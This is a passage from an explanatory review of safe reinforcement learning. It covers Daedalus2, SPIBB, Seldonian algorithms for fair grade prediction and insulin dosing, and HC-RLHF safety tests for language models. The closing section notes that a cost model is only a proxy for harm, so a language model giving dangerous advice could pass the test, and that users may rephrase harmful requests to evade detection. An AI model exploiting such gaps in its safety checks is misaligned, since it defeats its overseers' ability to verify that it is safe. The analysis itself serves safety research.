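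The corrected bound, kδ after k rounds, comes from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 25% after five rounds and reaches 100% after 20, where it no longer limits the risk. If the rounds were independent, the risk after 20 would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Thomas notes that nobody has shown that the lower figure holds for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data.

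To limit the total risk over 20 rounds to 5%, a user can set δ = 0.0025 in each round. Compared with δ = 0.05, this increases the capped bound's range penalty by about 80% and its variance penalty by about 35%.

### Why Daedalus2 falls outside the proof

Emptying the test set after each success wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all its test data. They used it for all their repeated experiments. Its test set grows with every round, but the proof no longer applies after the first change of policy.

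Once Daedalus2 has deployed a new policy, the importance-weighted returns it uses to test later candidates may no longer be unbiased estimates of their performance. Suppose a candidate passes its test in round 1. Daedalus2 deploys it, and it generates the training data for round 2, from which the search picks the next candidate. That choice depends on the round 1 test data, because the test result determined which policy generated the new training data. Daedalus2 then reuses the round 1 test data when it tests the new candidate. Daedalus2 with the exact bound is safe up to the first policy change, because until then the initial policy generates all the data whether or not a candidate fails.

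Thomas and colleagues argue that the bias is small because the old test data influence later candidates mainly through a single yes-or-no result. They also expect that the exact bound is conservative enough to far outweigh the bias. This second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the bootstrap, whose error rate in their check was already around 5%, which leaves no margin to absorb bias.

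### The three case studies

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulated problems. In the gridworld, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid from the top left to the bottom right, losing one point per step for at most ten steps. The agent starts with a reasonable handmade policy whose rescaled return is 0.22. The other two problems were mountain car and an advertising simulator like the one in the evaluation paper. This simulator was trained on data from a different company, which was in the Fortune 20.

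*High Confidence Policy Improvement* first tests the single-batch algorithm on mountain car, with 100 runs for each size of data set and no cross-validation. Using the exact bound, the algorithm never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it produced improvements with 900. Cross-validation reduced this number to 400. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods found an optimal policy.

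They then ran Daedalus2 on all three problems:

| Problem | New trajectories per round | Trajectories plotted | Runs | Policies wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 1,400 | 100 | 0% |
| Mountain car | 50 | 900 | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Advertising | 50, rising to 500 | 3,000 | 10 | 0% |

With the bootstrap, Daedalus2 could give approximate guarantees of improvement from as few as 50 trajectories. Cross-validation helped most at the start, when data were scarce, so Thomas and colleagues used it only until the first new policy was accepted. Using it throughout took much longer and improved the results little. In his dissertation, Thomas also ran the single-batch algorithm on the gridworld, with better estimators. After 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy. With 700, every method improved it, and cross-validation slightly reduced the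 bootstrap's gains by restricting the search more than necessary.

Repeating the process did better than using the same amount of data all at once. On mountain car with 200 trajectories, the single-batch algorithm with the t-test or the bootstrap reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 without cross-validation reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas and colleagues explain that each improved policy visits better parts of the problem, and its trajectories provide more information about even better policies. However, the two algorithms weren't compared at equal risk, because by 200 trajectories Daedalus2 had run four tests at 5% each and the single-batch algorithm only one.

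### How strong is the evidence?

The error rates are much lower than the theoretical limit. A mountain-car run of 900 trajectories has 18 rounds, so the corrected bound would allow up to a 90% chance of at least one error per run, even for the original Daedalus. The measured rate is below 0.6% for every method, which suggests that reusing test data did little harm here.

These conditions made errors easy to avoid, though. The initial policies in the gridworld and mountain car left a lot of room for improvement, so many candidates would have been better than the baseline, and accepting one of those is not an error. A harder test would start from a policy that can't be improved. Cho and colleagues included such a case for their own methods, and the error rate stayed close to the chosen level. The advertising result is also based on only ten runs. Even if a quarter of all runs contained an error,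 there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten.

Another weakness is that the guarantee treats the baseline as exact, although it is only an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the current one can pass without violating the guarantee. In the evaluation paper's simulator, if clicks occurred independently, an estimate of the existing policy's performance from 10,000 trajectories would typically be off by about 0.003 clicks, or nearly a third of the gain the replacement policy offered. Cho and colleagues criticise the 2015 algorithm for ignoring this uncertainty and instead bound the difference in performance between the two policies, and a later algorithm bounds the baseline policy's performance as well.

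A simulator also behaves the same way from one trajectory to the next, so none of these experiments tests the assumption of stationarity. Real visitors are less consistent. Theocharous and colleagues estimated a policy's click rate from about 300,000 trajectories recorded over several days on a hotel and entertainment company's website. The rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero and then recovered. Daedalus may respond poorly to such changes because it can settle on a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given state. Thomas points out that if conditions then changed, the data from that policy would provide little information about the alternatives.

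### Thousands of trajectories instead of millions

The advertising study covered 3,000 trajectories, whereas certifying one fixed policy on a similar simulator had taken 2 million in the evaluation paper. Thomas suggests in his dissertation that this is partly because the search looks for policies with a high predicted lower bound, while the policy in the evaluation paper came from a separate learning algorithm. Daedalus2 also gathers more informative data as its policies improve.

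The size of the available gain probably matters at least as much. The fixed policy was only 12% better than the one it would replace, while returns in the 2015 advertising study ranged from about 0.06 to 0.2. When variance is the main obstacle, the number of trajectories needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain ten times as large needs about a hundredth as many.

Results in Thomas's dissertation show how much the amount of data needed depends on the details of the simulator and estimator. Using data from the Fortune 20 company, Thomas evaluated a fixed policy that raised clicks per visit by about 15%, from 0.00432 to 0.00496. With 100,000 trajectories, the exact 95% lower bound was 0.00447, enough to certify an improvement with a twentieth of the data used in the evaluation paper. This simulator limited trajectories to 10 visits instead of 20, and the estimator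 weighted each reward only by the actions that came before it. Thomas did not measure how much each change contributed.

He also repeated the policy-improvement experiments on this simulator, using between 10,000 and 100,000 trajectories for the single-batch algorithm. For Daedalus2, he used 25,000 trajectories per round, about a week of data from a small company. These amounts are realistic for a website, but far more than the 3,000 in the original study. Thomas concludes that the method is practical for more problems than he had expected, but still impractical for many, especially those with long trajectories or new policies very different from the old ones.

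## Later safe reinforcement learning and the Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method lets its search propose almost any policy and relies on a test to stop the bad ones. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead limited where the new policy may differ from the current one. Their algorithm, SPIBB, copies the current policy wherever the records are too thin to support a change. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the current policy, and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

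### Copying the current policy where data are scarce

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each state, and uses the same records to estimate a model of the environment. If an action has fewer than N records in some state, the new policy must give it the same probability as the current policy does. Within that restriction, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest return in the model.

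Suppose the current policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the data contain too few records of the last two. The new policy keeps the probabilities of those two actions and gives the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value under the model. If every action is rare in every state, SPIBB returns the current policy unchanged, so it doesn't need a safety test or a No Solution Found output. A looser variant may lower a rare action's probability but not raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that this variant is safe, although it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

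For the original version they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the current policy's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S / δ)) − (estimated improvement)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible size of a return, and the estimated improvement comes from the model. The 2015 guarantee has no allowance like ζ, which is too large to be useful on one of the SPIBB paper's test problems, a five-by-five grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, so the theorem rules out only a fall in performance of more than about 127, when the largest possible fall is 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action whose probability the algorithm may change. The evidence that SPIBB is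 safe at practical settings therefore comes from experiments.

SPIBB's theory requires a finite number of fully observed states and data generated by the current policy, while the 2015 method can handle hidden or continuous states and data from several policies. However, the 2015 method performs worse when trajectories are long. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data needed by methods based on importance sampling can grow exponentially with a problem's length, whereas ζ grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if V stays fixed.

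They compared the methods on the grid, where the current policy's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the model improved the average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. The 2015 method was nearly safe even in the worst runs, but its average was well below the optimum. Both versions of SPIBB had higher averages, and the looser one outperformed the current policy even in its worst 1% of runs. When a random policy generated the data, which SPIBB's theory doesn't allow, SPIBB still did best, and improvement was harder to achieve with the 2015 method.

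This is good evidence that SPIBB uses data more efficiently on small problems with countable states, but the two methods weren't compared at equal risk. Laroche and colleagues tried several settings of the 2015 method and reported the best, δ = 0.9. If δ has its usual meaning, that setting permits a bad policy up to 90% of the time, and the plots show little about how the method compares with SPIBB at 5%.

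On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB's caution made it do worse than ordinary learning when the current policy was poor and data were scarce, since almost any change would have helped. But when the current policy was already close to the best, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. For a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a measure of how close the recorded states were, and used a neural network to estimate values. This version has no proof of safety, but with N of at least 8 it improved on the current policy even in the worst 10% of runs. The same network without SPIBB did worse than the current policy on average.

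### From one constraint to many

SPIBB and the 2015 method both guard only against a fall in the quantity they are designed to maximise. In the 2017 preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues noted that Thomas's earlier work allowed only this one constraint and considered only reinforcement learning. The preprint removed both limits, and a revised version appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Its acknowledgements credit the high-confidence policy improvement algorithms with starting this line of research.

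The usual way to design a learning algorithm is to choose a quantity and have the algorithm search for the solution that maximises it. In the new framework the designer instead searches for an algorithm a, and must ensure that

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and each gᵢ is a user-defined measure of one unwanted behaviour, which is positive when the solution shows that behaviour. An algorithm that meets these conditions is called *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, who uses statistics to predict the future of societies in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

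To recover the 2015 guarantee, let g(π) = ρ− − ρ(π). This is at most 0 exactly when the policy's performance reaches the baseline, so the condition becomes Pr(ρ(a(D)) ≥ ρ−) ≥ 1 − δ. No Solution Found has to count as acceptable, which means setting g to 0 or less for that output. (The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would make every refusal a violation, and the *Science* version corrects it.) The other parts correspond as follows:

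| 2015 method | Seldonian framework |
|---|---|
| Safe algorithm | Seldonian algorithm |
| Semi-safe algorithm | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
| Search for a candidate policy | Candidate selection |
| Lower bound on performance reaches ρ− | Upper bound on g is at most 0 |
| No Solution Found | No Solution Found |

Being able to define g is useful in cases like the hospital in the first section, where a treatment could raise the average outcome while killing a few patients. A doctor could add a constraint that deaths must not become more frequent. But each constraint has its own δᵢ, so the chance of violating at least one of them is only guaranteed to be at most the sum of the δᵢ.

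A designer could also discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the quantity being maximised, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with hypothetical job applicants from two groups, whose average aptitudes are 1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score is their true aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé score, which on average underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount. More data can't remove this gap of 0.67 between the groups' average errors, because closing it makes the predictions less accurate overall. Too small a penalty leaves much of the gap, while too large a penalty reduces accuracy unnecessarily, and the user can't tell whether a given penalty is too small or too large without further analysis. With a Seldonian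 algorithm, the user only has to specify the largest gap they will accept.

The same example shows how much more data an exact guarantee can require. With the gap limited to 0.1 and δ set to 0.05, a Seldonian algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while a quasi-Seldonian one based on the t-test needed about 1,500. Both kept their error rates below 5%.

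### Predicting students' grades

The first study with real data used the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance-exam scores. Thomas and colleagues defined the unwanted behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction error for men and for women, with δ = 0.05. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within the limit.

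The preprint reports a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 for the standard methods, on a scale where an A is 4 and a B is 3, and 0.03 or less for the quasi-Seldonian ones, whose predictions were slightly less accurate overall. Adding a penalty to ordinary regression left a gap of 0.26 at one weight and 0.04 at ten times that weight, so a user who guessed a good weight could have got nearly the same result. But these figures come from leaving out one student at a time and training on the rest. The 43,303 training sets are almost identical, so the study can't show how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data.

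A second experiment with the same students is better evidence on that point. The task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials and varying amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five. Two existing methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

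### Adjusting insulin doses

The framework's reinforcement learning study concerns type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a patient injects an amount of insulin given by

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

A doctor chooses CF and CR for each patient. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, while too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The doctor specified a range for CF and a range for CR, and the patient used a new random pair from those ranges each day. The return penalised both high and low blood sugar, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common.

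The algorithm differs from the 2015 design in three ways. It chooses among 27 candidates fixed in advance, each covering a quarter of the doctor's original range, instead of searching for one. It tests all of them on all the data, with a correction for multiple tests, instead of holding some data back. It also computes an upper bound on how well the current treatment avoids low blood sugar and accepts a candidate only if its lower bound is at least that high, whereas the 2015 algorithm treated its baseline as exact. The 27 candidates and the current treatment require 28 bounds, so each must hold at level 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. If several candidates pass, the algorithm selects the one with the highest predicted return.

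With plenty of data, the correction makes each margin of error about 77% wider than in a single test at the 5% level. Setting aside a fifth of the data to search for a candidate would widen it by only about 12%. Fixing the candidates in advance avoids the risk that a search on a small training set picks a bad one, but it suits only users who already have a short list. Evaluation is also much easier than in the advertising problem. The policy sets CF and CR once for the whole day, so each day has one importance weight instead of a product over many steps. In the basic version of the algorithm, a candidate's estimate is the average over the days whose settings fell inside its quarter of the range. The experiments reduced the variance by adding a correction from an imperfect model of the patient.

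In 200 trials at each amount of data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more prevalent, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate below about 1.5%. The same algorithm without the constraint often did when data were scarce, although the return it maximised already penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm found an improvement in some trials with one month of data and in every trial with five months. It began to return new treatments frequently at about 75 days, when the unconstrained algorithm's failure rate had fallen to about 5%, so the guarantee caused little delay.

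A further experiment tested whether the algorithm would reject every candidate when it should. Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid any increase in the time spent with high blood sugar. They had checked that each of the 27 candidates would either violate this constraint or lower the return. The algorithm output No Solution Found in all 32 trials.

They made the change because the original constraint did not limit the time spent with high blood sugar, and the new treatments had often increased it. Here the researchers knew what to look for and could add the constraint, but Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not solve the problem of unwanted behaviour "that the user never considered".

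### Language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Thomas, applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. A 2023 method called Safe RLHF uses the reward model to score helpfulness and trains a second model, the *cost model*, to score harm. It maximises reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a threshold τ, but does not guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold.

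HC-RLHF adds a high-confidence safety test to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The candidate model can answer held-out prompts itself, and the cost model can score the answers before any user sees them, so the test doesn't need importance sampling, which was the main practical difficulty of the 2015 method.

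Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t_B and t_n are the corresponding quantiles of Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin does the same job as the predicted lower bound in the 2015 search. The safety test then computes a t-test upper bound on the average cost over the held-out prompts, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if the bound is low enough. (As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, which makes no difference when τ is 0 but would make the test too lenient for the negative thresholds below.)

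To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 training prompts resampled for each trial. None of the returned models was unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row, so the result supports a rate below the limit, though only just. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models without it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the pessimistic training works, but it doesn't show whether the test would stop a harmful model. The insulin study did check this, by using a constraint that was impossible to satisfy.

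The second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a model of 3 billion parameters, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the safety test. It covered five thresholds, where a lower number is stricter:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate Safe RLHF's failure rate. HC-RLHF also trains towards a stricter target than the nominal one, so it should have some advantage, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a lower threshold. The extra caution didn't obviously make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. On harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's response in 46 cases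 and Safe RLHF's in 29.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which are only a proxy for harm. If the cost model fails to penalize some kind of dangerous advice, a language model that gives such advice can pass the safety test no matter how much data is used. The threshold of 0 also has no fixed meaning in terms of what people would call harmful, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two responses to a prompt is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would fit those human judgements equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. The average cost can also be below 0 even if a few responses are very harmful.

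Finally, the prompts that users send must come from the same distribution as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common. In the advertising problem, visitors' habits drifted for reasons unrelated to the policy, but some users of a language model will deliberately look for prompts on which it fails.
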